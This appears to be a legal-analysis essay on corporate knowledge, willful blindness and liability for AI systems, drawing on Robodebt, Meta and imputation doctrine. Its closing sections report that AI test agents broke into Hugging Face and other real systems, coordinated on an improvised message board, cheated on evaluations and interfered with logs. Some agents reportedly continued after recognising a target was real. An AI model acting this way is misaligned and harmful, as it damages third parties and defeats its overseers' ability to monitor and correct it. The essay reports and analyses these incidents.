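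By January 2017, the press was questioning whether the scheme was legal, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had begun an inquiry. Malisa Golightly, the senior Human Services official in charge of the scheme, who has since died, wrote to colleagues that she wanted to be ready with an answer but "not scare the horses". She doubted that they needed outside legal advice yet. Two days later, the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, recommended a full legal review if the department wanted assurance. The review never took place, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Golightly had most likely decided against it.

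Lawyers also left advice in draft and failed to make sure senior officials saw it, which the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called an "alarming feature," according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. The law firm Clayton Utz prepared advice that nobody finalized or gave to the head of Social Services, who said she didn't learn of it until November 2019. If advice stays in draft indefinitely, the lawyers can say they raised the problem while their superiors can say they never received any advice.

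The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that both departments either finalize draft advice within three months or record why they had not. This would require someone to take responsibility for leaving advice unfinished, though it would not force anyone to ask for advice.

The consulting firm PwC also reviewed the scheme in 2017. Human Services paid for PwC's final report, which was nearly complete, but never received it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the likely reason was fear that the report would become public, and that the decision was probably Golightly's. The responsible minister had already seen slides that were just as critical, but those were confidential Cabinet material. The missing report therefore kept the public ignorant, not the minister, and made it easier for the government to deny the problem.

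In April 2017, the acting ombudsman concluded, against his staff's recommendation, that the scheme was lawful. It continued until late 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government then canceled the debts and promised to repay the money. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme pursued thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing, and was linked to suicides.

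### Who was responsible for Robodebt

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its 2023 report. The Anti-Corruption Commission first decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that the Commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy took over the investigation. The results came out in March 2026, and the two inquiries disagreed about most of the six people.

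| Person | Royal Commission | National Anti-Corruption Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services | Knew the proposal would mislead Cabinet and did not correct it | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled officials at Social Services |
| Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
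| Catherine Halbert, an official at Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly held back advice her superiors did not want | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Helped mislead Cabinet, stopped a request for legal advice and told PwC not to deliver its report | No corrupt conduct |
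| Scott Morrison, then minister for Social Services | May have known the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided an obvious question | No corrupt conduct |

Musolino's case shows how hard it is to prove that someone chose not to know. The Royal Commission reasoned that an experienced lawyer who had read the available advice must have seen that the legal arguments were weak, and that Musolino said nothing because her superiors did not want to hear it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed that she probably feared Golightly's reaction. But it accepted that she relied on specialists, that none of them had told her the arguments were weak, and that she had recommended a review. It expressly left open whether she had done her job with enough skill and care.

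Neither inquiry was applying *Global-Tech*, which is an American decision, but the results reflect a similar distinction. The commission made its two findings of corruption against people who had actively misled others, and it cleared those whom the Royal Commission had accused mainly of failing to ask or speak up.

One person's deception can also give other people an honest excuse. Musolino testified that the Ombudsman's report had reassured her that the legal question was settled. The commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the inquiry that produced the report. Anyone who relied on the report without knowing about the deception could sincerely believe the scheme was lawful.

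Ministers benefited too. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, argues that because officials gave no clear legal warning, ministers could maintain that the scheme was sound. According to the Goulburn Post, the Royal Commission thought that one later minister, Christian Porter, should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it had.

The commission's investigation is unlikely to lead to any prosecutions. The commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities, and decided there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a crime against Withnell or Wilson. Some of their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

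### Meta's research on young users

Robodebt's managers avoided getting an answer, whereas plaintiffs suing Meta allege that the company had answers and hid them. According to Reuters' *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, the plaintiffs say that Meta's own research documented a causal link between its products and harm to mental health, but that the company told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. TechSpot reports that Meta says the plaintiffs took its documents out of context.

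In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of a court in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised employees to "remove," "block," "button up" or "limit" parts of internal studies on harm to teenagers to reduce the company's legal liability, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. She ordered Meta to hand over four documents from 2022 and 2023. Attorney-client privilege normally keeps such conversations confidential, but she applied an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud.

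Meta called these "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said it had not deleted or destroyed any findings. The judge did not decide whether employees had followed the advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). That leaves a large gap in the evidence, because a researcher who was told to limit a study may not have done so.

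Other judges have been less willing to set privilege aside. In January 2026, a federal judge in California said the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about the company's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In June, a federal magistrate judge also rejected the exception but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). Comparing the versions could show what changed, even if the lawyers' messages stay secret.

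The DC ruling still stands after the city's highest court declined in July to overturn it, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta. That standard is hard to meet, so the decision does not mean the appeals judges would have ruled the same way.

Meta also lost two jury trials over child safety in the spring of 2026. In one, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive products that harmed a young user, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). That verdict was about product design and does not settle whether Meta suppressed research about its products.

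If the allegations about the research are true, willful blindness describes only part of what happened. A company that has found evidence of harm knows about it, even if its lawyers' edits to the report make that knowledge harder for others to prove. Canceling the next study to avoid a firmer answer would be closer to willful blindness, like the insurer stopping its reviews.

### Privilege and short retention

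Attorney-client privilege exists so that people can tell their lawyers the truth and get useful advice. A company that discovers a possible violation needs to be able to ask its lawyers how serious it is without creating evidence for the other side.

The same protection helps a company test its AI system without giving outsiders the results, as Workday did with its bias tests. An executive who reads a privileged report still knows what it says. But if the lawyers keep the report and tell the executive only that they are "managing the legal risk", the executive may not know. Pentalpha instead kept its lawyer ignorant and got an opinion that it could show to others.

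Deleting records quickly also has legitimate purposes. Old records cost money to store and can expose private information if stolen, and privacy laws may require a company to delete personal data it no longer needs. Courts generally expect companies to stop routine deletion once they can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, but the important records may be gone by then.

Suppose the insurer deletes its agent's logs after 30 days, while patients have six months to appeal. By the time most appeals arrive, nobody can see why the agent proposed the denial. Privacy is a weak justification if the insurer keeps the patients' medical claims for years and deletes only the agent's reasoning. The insurer could also remove the patients' names and keep a monthly count of denials and reversals, since deleting that count would not protect any patient's privacy.

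## What a company knows when only its software knows

Suppose the insurer keeps its agent's logs. For each denial, the agent records its estimate of the chance that a doctor would overturn it, and last year that estimate was above 50% for 4,000 denials. The nurse's screen doesn't show this estimate, and no employee has ever opened the log. If a statute penalizes insurers that knowingly deny valid claims, a prosecutor must show that the insurer knew the claims were valid, but the information is only in its software.

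A company has no mind, so courts rely on imputation, a legal rule that treats one party's act or knowledge as another's. American courts have imputed knowledge to companies in two main ways, and both depend on what employees know.

### From one employee to many

Under the usual rule, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. If a crime requires knowledge, at least one employee must have had it. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, give the example of an employee who certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. A colleague knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but it may not be criminally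 liable because neither employee knowingly lied.

In *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that this rule encourages companies to leave information scattered. He imagines a gas pipeline that explodes because the office staff knew the safety standards, the field staff knew how the pipeline was running, and nobody knew both. The company could escape conviction even if an executive had cut off communication between the two departments to limit its liability. Willful blindness probably wouldn't cover that executive, because she kept other people ignorant rather than herself.

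Some courts have closed this gap by combining what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report that a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash through several smaller checks. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and said this kind of instruction was necessary for a company with a "compartmentalized structure".

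Lawyers disagree about how much the case proves. According to Diamantis, the jury acquitted the employees because none of them knew about both the law and the transactions. But Nyquist and colleagues point out that the appeals court relied on evidence that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report them because the man was "a good customer". If one employee knew everything, respondeat superior was enough, and the court did not need to combine what different employees knew.

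Diamantis also argues that combining what employees know does not mean anyone has drawn the conclusion that follows. Suppose two tellers each pay the same customer $5,500, and a third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions over $10,000. Combining their knowledge gives the bank three facts, but someone still has to notice that the customer is the same person and add the two payments. If courts credit a company with every conclusion that follows from what its employees know, they treat it as if it could never overlook anything.

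Later courts have mostly resisted the rule when a company's guilt depended on it. In 2010, a federal appeals court refused to let a plaintiff prove fraud by combining "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who may never have been in contact. In a 2015 ruling on the utility PG&E, a judge let stand charges based on its employees' combined actions, but the jury could later convict only if it found that a particular employee had acted willfully. The US Justice Department has also moved away from the rule. Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, said in 2025 that foreign-bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct instead of "collective knowledge theories", though he later acknowledged there might be exceptions.

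The rule may survive for companies that deliberately keep their employees apart, because courts are reluctant to reward that. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, would also apply it to companies whose internal controls have become too weak to do what the law requires.

Neither rule applies to the insurer's log. No employee knows about the 4,000 denials, so there is no knowledge to impute to the company or combine across employees. As the insurer replaces more claims staff with AI agents, fewer people remain whose knowledge could be used against it.

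### Treating software as part of the company

Summarizing his work for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis warns that this encourages companies to automate too early. A company that is liable for its employees' misconduct but not its software's has a reason to switch before the software is safe. Sometimes a prosecutor can find an employee who designed the software to break the law, and can then hold the company liable under respondeat superior. If the designer was merely careless, this works only if the law punishes carelessness.

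Most liability requires both an act and a mental state, which Diamantis treats separately. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) proposes that an algorithm's conduct should count as a company's own act if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. Control means the power to design the algorithm, shut it down, modify it or override its decisions. No single power is decisive, and a company may hold one indirectly, through its influence over another company.

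He requires benefit as well as control because control alone would make companies responsible for too much. A social media company can modify or shut down its platform, but he thinks it would be unfair to hold the company automatically responsible whenever a user steals someone's identity there.

Under this test, the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe acted for Uber, which designed it, could override it and stood to profit from it. Wanda Holbrook's death in 2015 is a harder case. A robot crushed her at the car-parts factory where she worked. Her employer benefited from the robot but apparently had not designed it, and may have been unable to modify or override it. If so, the robot's conduct would not be the employer's act, and her husband would have to seek compensation from the company that made or maintained the robot.

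The insurer can override its agent or switch it off, and the insurer keeps the savings, so the denials would probably be the insurer's own acts. They might also be the vendor's acts, since the vendor designed the model and earns fees from it. Diamantis admits that courts would need a lot of evidence to work out who controls what, and that "substantial" is a vague standard.

*The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) proposes parity for mental states. A company that uses algorithms to do employees' work should be treated as having the same mental state as a company whose employees behave the same way. If an insurer's clerks had written "probably valid" on 4,000 claims and then denied them, a jury could easily infer that the insurer knew what it was doing. Parity would let the jury draw the same inference if an AI agent had done this instead.

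Comparing an agent to a clerk is less convincing when the only evidence is a pattern of wrong denials. We infer that clerks knew a claim was valid because people who read a file usually understand it. An agent could produce the same pattern through one fault, such as treating a missing record as proof that nothing happened. Courts would therefore need to look at what information the agent used, or treating it like a clerk could lead them to mistake a software error for knowing misconduct.

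In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis suggests that what counts as corporate knowledge should vary with a company's industry, size and complexity. On that view, a court could expect more of a company that handles toxic chemicals, where finding out may cost little and a crime can do great harm. Diamantis thinks that compliance costs a large company more than a small one, but that its crimes also harm the public more, so size could justify either a looser or a stricter standard.

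### A formula for corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure what a company knows. The idea is that a company knows something if it can get a reliable answer quickly, much as a person knows a phone number stored in a notebook they always carry. Perrier calls each way of getting an answer a pipeline. It might search the company's records, have a language model summarize them, and then check the summary. Since any of these steps can fail, the total error rate is

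$$\varepsilon^{\text{tot}} = 1-(1-\varepsilon^{\text{ret}})(1-\varepsilon^{\text{gen}})(1-\varepsilon^{\text{ver}})$$

where the three rates on the right are for retrieval, generation and verification. The formula assumes that errors in one step do not make errors in another more likely. The score of a pipeline $\pi$ for a proposition $\varphi$ is then

$$s_\pi(\varphi) = \frac{1}{1+\mathbb{E}[T_\pi]/\tau^\star}\,(1-\varepsilon_\pi^{\text{tot}})$$

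Here $\mathbb{E}[T_\pi]$ is the expected cost of getting the answer, usually in time, and $\tau^\star$ is a reference time that depends on the context. A perfectly accurate pipeline that takes exactly the reference time scores 0.5. The company's organizational knowledge metric is the best score among all its pipelines, and the company counts as knowing the proposition if that score reaches a threshold $\theta_C$:

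$$S_S(\varphi)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}s_\pi(\varphi)\ \ge\ \theta_C$$

Suppose the proposition is that more than a tenth of an insurer's denials last month were wrong, and the reference time is an eight-hour working day. A doctor could re-examine a hundred of the denials in 40 hours, with a 5% error rate. The insurer's software could compare the denials with its full medical archive in one hour, in three steps with error rates of 4%, 3% and 5%.

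- Software: the total error is 1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 0.115, so the score is 1/(1 + 1/8) × 0.885 ≈ 0.79.
- Doctor: the score is 1/(1 + 40/8) × 0.95 ≈ 0.16.

The insurer's metric is the higher score, 0.79. With a threshold of 0.7, the insurer counts as knowing the answer even though nobody has run the comparison.

Measured error rates are only estimates, so Perrier also calculates a conservative score that replaces each rate with an upper limit, which the company records in a "validation certificate". One way to get the limit from a test on $n$ cases is to add $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured rate, where $1-\delta$ is the desired confidence. If the insurer has tested each step on 200 cases, 95% confidence adds about 8.7 percentage points to each error rate, and the software's score drops to 0.59. With 2,000 cases, it adds only 2.7 points, and the score is 0.72. The same software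 can therefore pass or fail the conservative test depending on how many cases the insurer has tested.

Perrier then matches the model to legal standards.

| Legal standard | Condition in the model | How the insurer might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a pipeline whose conservative score reaches a high threshold | It ran the comparison and saw the result |
| Constructive knowledge (what it ought to have known) | The best available score reaches a threshold of reasonableness, but the company did not run that pipeline | It never thought of running the comparison |
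| Willful blindness | A cheap pipeline scores close to 1, and the company deliberately avoids it | A manager told staff not to run the comparison |
| Recklessness | The company relies on a system despite a certificate showing a dangerously low score | It kept using the agent after tests showed that it often missed records |
| Negligence | The company can establish too few of the facts that matter legally | It has no good way to check its denials |

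For negligence, Perrier adds up the facts that the company is able to know, giving each a weight $w$ for its importance:

$$\mathcal{K}=\frac{\sum_{\varphi} w(\varphi)\,\mathbf{1}\{S_S(\varphi)\ge\theta(\varphi)\}}{\sum_{\varphi} w(\varphi)}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a fact that passes its threshold and 0 otherwise. A company that could establish half of the important facts, by weight, would have an index of 0.5.

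The row on willful blindness omits the Supreme Court's requirement that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable. Perrier's score measures only how cheap and reliable a test is, and an insurer might have a near-perfect test for a problem it has no reason to suspect. In Perrier's own examples, a regulator or a data scientist first warns of a problem, and that warning makes the company's refusal to investigate suspicious.

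Perrier also confuses a test's quality with its result in an example about a medical device. A reliable monitoring system finds too many failures, and Perrier says the resulting low score means the device is unsafe. By the model's definition, though, a low score means the test is slow or inaccurate. A court would have to distinguish the two, since a company can learn from a fast, accurate test that its device is unsafe.

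### Who sets the threshold

To illustrate the model, Perrier simulated two companies that searched the same 62 invented documents for answers to four legal questions. One searched by keyword. The other searched by meaning and had an OpenAI model check the results. Some documents used euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing, which a keyword search would probably miss. The company that searched by meaning scored 0.83 on all four questions, above the threshold of 0.7, while the one that searched by keyword failed all four.

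But on two of those questions, the keyword search found the right documents. It took about six seconds instead of two, which lowered its score to about 0.63. The scores imply a reference time of roughly ten seconds. With a reference time of one minute, the keyword search would have scored about 0.91 on those questions and passed. Four extra seconds of searching seems a poor reason to treat a company as not knowing about a document.

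The insurer example is just as sensitive to the reference time. If the reference time is one hour, the software's score falls to 0.44 and the insurer counts as not knowing the answer. If it is a working month of 160 hours, even the doctor's slow review scores 0.76. Whoever chooses the reference time therefore has as much influence over the result as whoever chooses the threshold.

Perrier leaves the basis for thresholds to future research and suggests studying regulators' guidance and enforcement. A regulator could set both numbers in advance for a particular fact, such as an insurer's rate of wrongful denials, so companies would know what to expect. A court that chose them after the harm could pick numbers that produced the verdict it already favored. Companies should not choose them either, although the model lists the reference time among the parameters of the company's own systems.

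### Software as evidence about people

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using the features of a company's software as evidence about the people who built and deployed it. They do not treat the software as part of the company's mind.

An AI system's goal is evidence of its developers' intent. If developers rewarded a system for getting around copyright protections, that would be direct evidence that they intended infringement, whereas a goal of maximizing engagement "at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence. The system's predictions are evidence of what people could foresee, because a developer can't credibly call a harm unforeseeable if the logs show that its own system predicted it. Safeguards are evidence of care, which Mukherjee and Chang assess with a classic test of negligence: a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the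 probability of the harm times its size. They would then draw a graph of how each person, company and AI system contributed to the harm.

In the insurer's case, the 8% savings goal is weak evidence of intent, since some savings could be legitimate. The logged estimates are much stronger evidence of foreseeability. Leaving them off the nurse's screen suggests a lack of care, and investigators can ask whoever designed the screen why they left the estimates out.

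The method shows what people ought to have known, but it still cannot show that anyone read the log. It may therefore be enough to establish negligence, but usually not to satisfy a statute that requires someone to have acted "knowingly". Mukherjee and Chang also cite *Bank of New England* to support treating employees' combined knowledge as the company's, which gives the case more weight than many later courts have.

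### Whether stored data is knowledge

Mukherjee and Chang go further and count a model's training data as "embedded knowledge", arguing that a developer who trains a system on data about known risks cannot later claim ignorance of them. But a language model's training data may include much of the public internet, with warnings about almost every known hazard. Its developer could then hardly claim ignorance of any hazard, like the bank that supposedly knew everything its employees' knowledge implied. Mukherjee and Chang leave the limits of this idea to the courts.

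The argument for imputing knowledge to a company depends on what its software did with the information. If the proof that a patient tried a cheaper drug is in an archive that nobody has searched, the insurer is in much the same position as a company with an unread letter in a warehouse. If the agent read the proof and denied the claim anyway, the insurer looks more like a company whose clerk ignored the file. The argument is strongest for the log, because it records the agent's conclusion that a doctor would probably overturn the denial, and nobody would have to piece that together from scattered facts.

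Perrier's metric would give the archived record and the log entry the same score if a search could find both equally quickly and reliably, even though quick access matters less when nobody has a reason to search.

### Whether companies would buy systems that know less

In Perrier's model, better technology can raise the knowledge metric but never lower it, so a company that fears liability has some reason to buy worse technology. The insurer might ask its vendor for an agent that makes no estimates, or test its software on 200 cases instead of 2,000.

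Perrier partly anticipates this by treating low capacity as possible evidence of negligence. In one example, a bank keeps an outdated system for detecting money laundering while its competitors adopt better ones. Perrier argues that a regulator could hold the bank responsible for what it would have learned from a system it had the data and staff to build. This discourages avoidable ignorance when liability depends on what a company should have known, but the bank may still be safer with the old system when liability requires actual knowledge.

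Diamantis's parity rule is harder to evade in this way because it depends on what the company does. An insurer that removed the estimates but kept denying the same claims would still show the same pattern of behavior, though a court would have less evidence for telling knowledge from error. (Strict liability would avoid the problem by making the company's knowledge irrelevant.)

### What directors must do to find out

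Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, thinks true gaps in liability are rare, because victims can usually trace harm to a failure in design, testing or supervision. But he accepts that a gap can remain when an offense requires knowledge that no person or company had, as in the insurer's case. He also examines directors' duties to find out what their company's AI is doing.

Delaware law governs many large US companies. Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, it requires directors to set up and maintain a system of internal controls. The standard for liability is hard to meet, because under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) directors are liable only if they "utterly" failed to implement controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them. Since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), courts have been more open to lawsuits over "mission critical" risks, which for a health insurer plausibly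 include denying valid claims.

Directors also may not ignore red flags that a careful observer would see. A warning in a log that nobody opens is hardly visible, so this rule does little for the patients until someone reads the log. The duty to set up controls matters more because it gives the board a reason to make sure someone reads it. This partly makes up for the willful blindness doctrine, which gives a company little reason to start looking. However, Petrin notes that Delaware's framework is untested for AI. The patients also ordinarily could not sue directors for breaching the duty, because directors owe it to the company.

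Directors still have to understand the reports they receive. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia said that directors cannot excuse themselves by saying they had too much to read. It accepted that AI could help them navigate board papers but warned against substituting AI summaries for careful reading. If a summary left out the 4,000 doubtful denials, the insurer's directors would be as poorly informed as the nurse, though they would have far more power to ask for the full report.

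In the long run, Petrin wants companies to owe a duty to use AI safely that does not depend on any individual's mistake. He thinks American court decisions that combine several employees' states of mind could support this, and so reads them more hopefully than Nyquist and colleagues do. The patients would then have to show that the insurer ran its claims process badly, but would not need to find anyone who had read the log. That would suit a claim for compensation, but it would not justify convicting the insurer of doing something "knowingly".

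## The claim that the AI acted on its own

Diamantis wants courts to treat what a company's software does as the company's own act. A company facing a lawsuit has reason to argue the opposite, that its AI acted on its own and nobody at the company did anything wrong. This argument has fared badly when a company's AI gave information to the public. It is much stronger when a law applies only to people who intended the act.

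### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required passengers to apply before the flight, and it refused him the discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to ban this kind of defense. It also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

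In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal member wrote that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

If the chatbot had been a separate entity, Moffatt would have had a claim against something with no money. The argument about the link is more sensible, but it makes customers responsible for catching the chatbot's mistakes, much as Tschider says companies do through their contracts. Moffatt had no obvious reason to trust one part of the airline's website less than another. He also did not have to show that anyone at Air Canada knew the chatbot was wrong.

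In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results, and treated them as Google's own statements. This classification matters a great deal for a search engine because most of what it displays is other people's writing.

Neither case is a strong test of the defense. A chatbot that misstates a discount policy is doing a job the company clearly gave it, but doing it badly. In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their agents had done things nobody seems to have asked for.

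### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could exploit software flaws to retrieve hidden answers. Some agents looked for the answers on Hugging Face instead.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee in September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a message board that the agents had improvised, and about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

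OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". That seems to be true of the break-in itself. OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access, and they got it by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI hosted so that models could install software.

People at OpenAI chose to run the agents with few safeguards. To measure the models' full abilities, they made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests and switched off the filters that protect OpenAI's public products. The company also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

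The need to measure a model's full ability explains the missing filters much better than the missing monitors. A filter that blocks an attack lowers the model's score, but a monitor that alerts staff interrupts a test only when something has gone wrong.

The tasks also put the agents under pressure. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. In the wage simulation described earlier, models began breaking the law when no lawful action could meet their target. OpenAI's agents could have given up instead, but they rarely did.

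OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out the service the agents were using to communicate. Staff fixed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board. The leaders who handled the outage had the power to stop the tests but, according to OpenAI, did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

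Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came three days later.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Two of the organizations had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

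Anthropic had told the models to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. It had also told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environment, and neither company knew. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have caught the error by checking the connections beforehand or by reading the logs more carefully.

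The models did not all respond in the same way to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
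- An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the fault lay more in how people had set up the test than in what the models were trying to do. It said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. OpenAI put more weight on its models' misbehavior, though it also listed its own lapses.

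Each explanation has some advantage for the company giving it. Anthropic's explanation, a failure of setup, makes its product look safer but makes it easier to argue that people were careless. OpenAI's explanation, misbehavior by the models, makes the break-in look less like any employee's decision, but it is awkward for a company that sells the models to admit. In these accounts, neither company argued that it should escape responsibility because the AI had acted alone, but a lawyer for OpenAI could start to build that argument from the phrase "no human directed".

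### Whether an agent is just a tool

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event on September 25, he objected to language that treats AI agents like people, which he sees as an attempt to shield companies from liability for harm they caused. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also insisted that "audit trails tell the real story", according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

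Anthropic's records fit this description fairly well. The company told its models to break into a machine, and they broke into machines, though not the intended ones. Anthropic itself concluded that the models "did what their evaluation asked".

OpenAI's records show that agents given the same kind of test behaved differently. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another did not run unauthorized code until a different agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorization. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI's instructions alone therefore cannot explain why some agents joined in and others did not.

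The audit trail may also have gaps. Painter testified that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs. An investigator who relied only on the logs might miss the conduct that a person or an AI had most reason to conceal.

However, Ferguson's conclusion that companies should answer for their agents does not depend on his claim that the agents only did as they were told. A carmaker can be liable for brakes that fail, even if it did not intend them to. The conclusion is also easier to defend than the claim, which, taken literally, implies that somebody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face.

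Two years earlier, Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, and the agency dropped its order against the company in 2025 under his leadership. He had seemed much more protective of AI companies then, but the two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers would have decided whether to post fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself.

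The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, September 30, 2026). On October 15, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency wants documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

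The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and usually does not have to prove that anyone intended harm. But it would have to show that consumer law covers a break-in at another company. In his Rytr dissent, Ferguson argued that an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that people could not avoid. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, so the FTC might have to show either that Hugging Face's users were injured or that a company broke a promise about its safeguards.

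### Why the break-in may not be a crime

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the report would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) uses Ohm's comparison to introduce a debate among lawyers about why a real indictment would be so difficult.

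The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. According to the Justice Department, prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time why the access was unauthorized. Johnson and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) both point out that a human who did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges.

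Nobody at OpenAI clearly meets this requirement. The staff who launched the test wanted agents to attack the software in the test, and OpenAI says they did not know that agents were inside Hugging Face. Some agents recognized that they had no permission, but the government cannot prosecute an agent. The company's guilt ordinarily depends on the "wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* ("scienter" means a guilty state of mind). So every element of the crime may be present even though no single defendant meets them all.

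Diamantis's parity rule would close this gap by treating the company as if employees had written what the agents wrote. But it is only a proposal, and the comparison with employees is hard to apply. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that judges and jurors may struggle to imagine a human doing things that only an AI agent can easily do. For example, it is hard to picture 700 employees secretly cooperating for days to cheat on separate tests.

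OpenAI might not be guilty even if the agents had been human employees, because respondeat superior requires employees to have acted at least partly for the company's benefit. These agents spoiled the results of OpenAI's test and broke into OpenAI's network as well as Hugging Face's. If employees had done that, OpenAI could plausibly call itself a victim.

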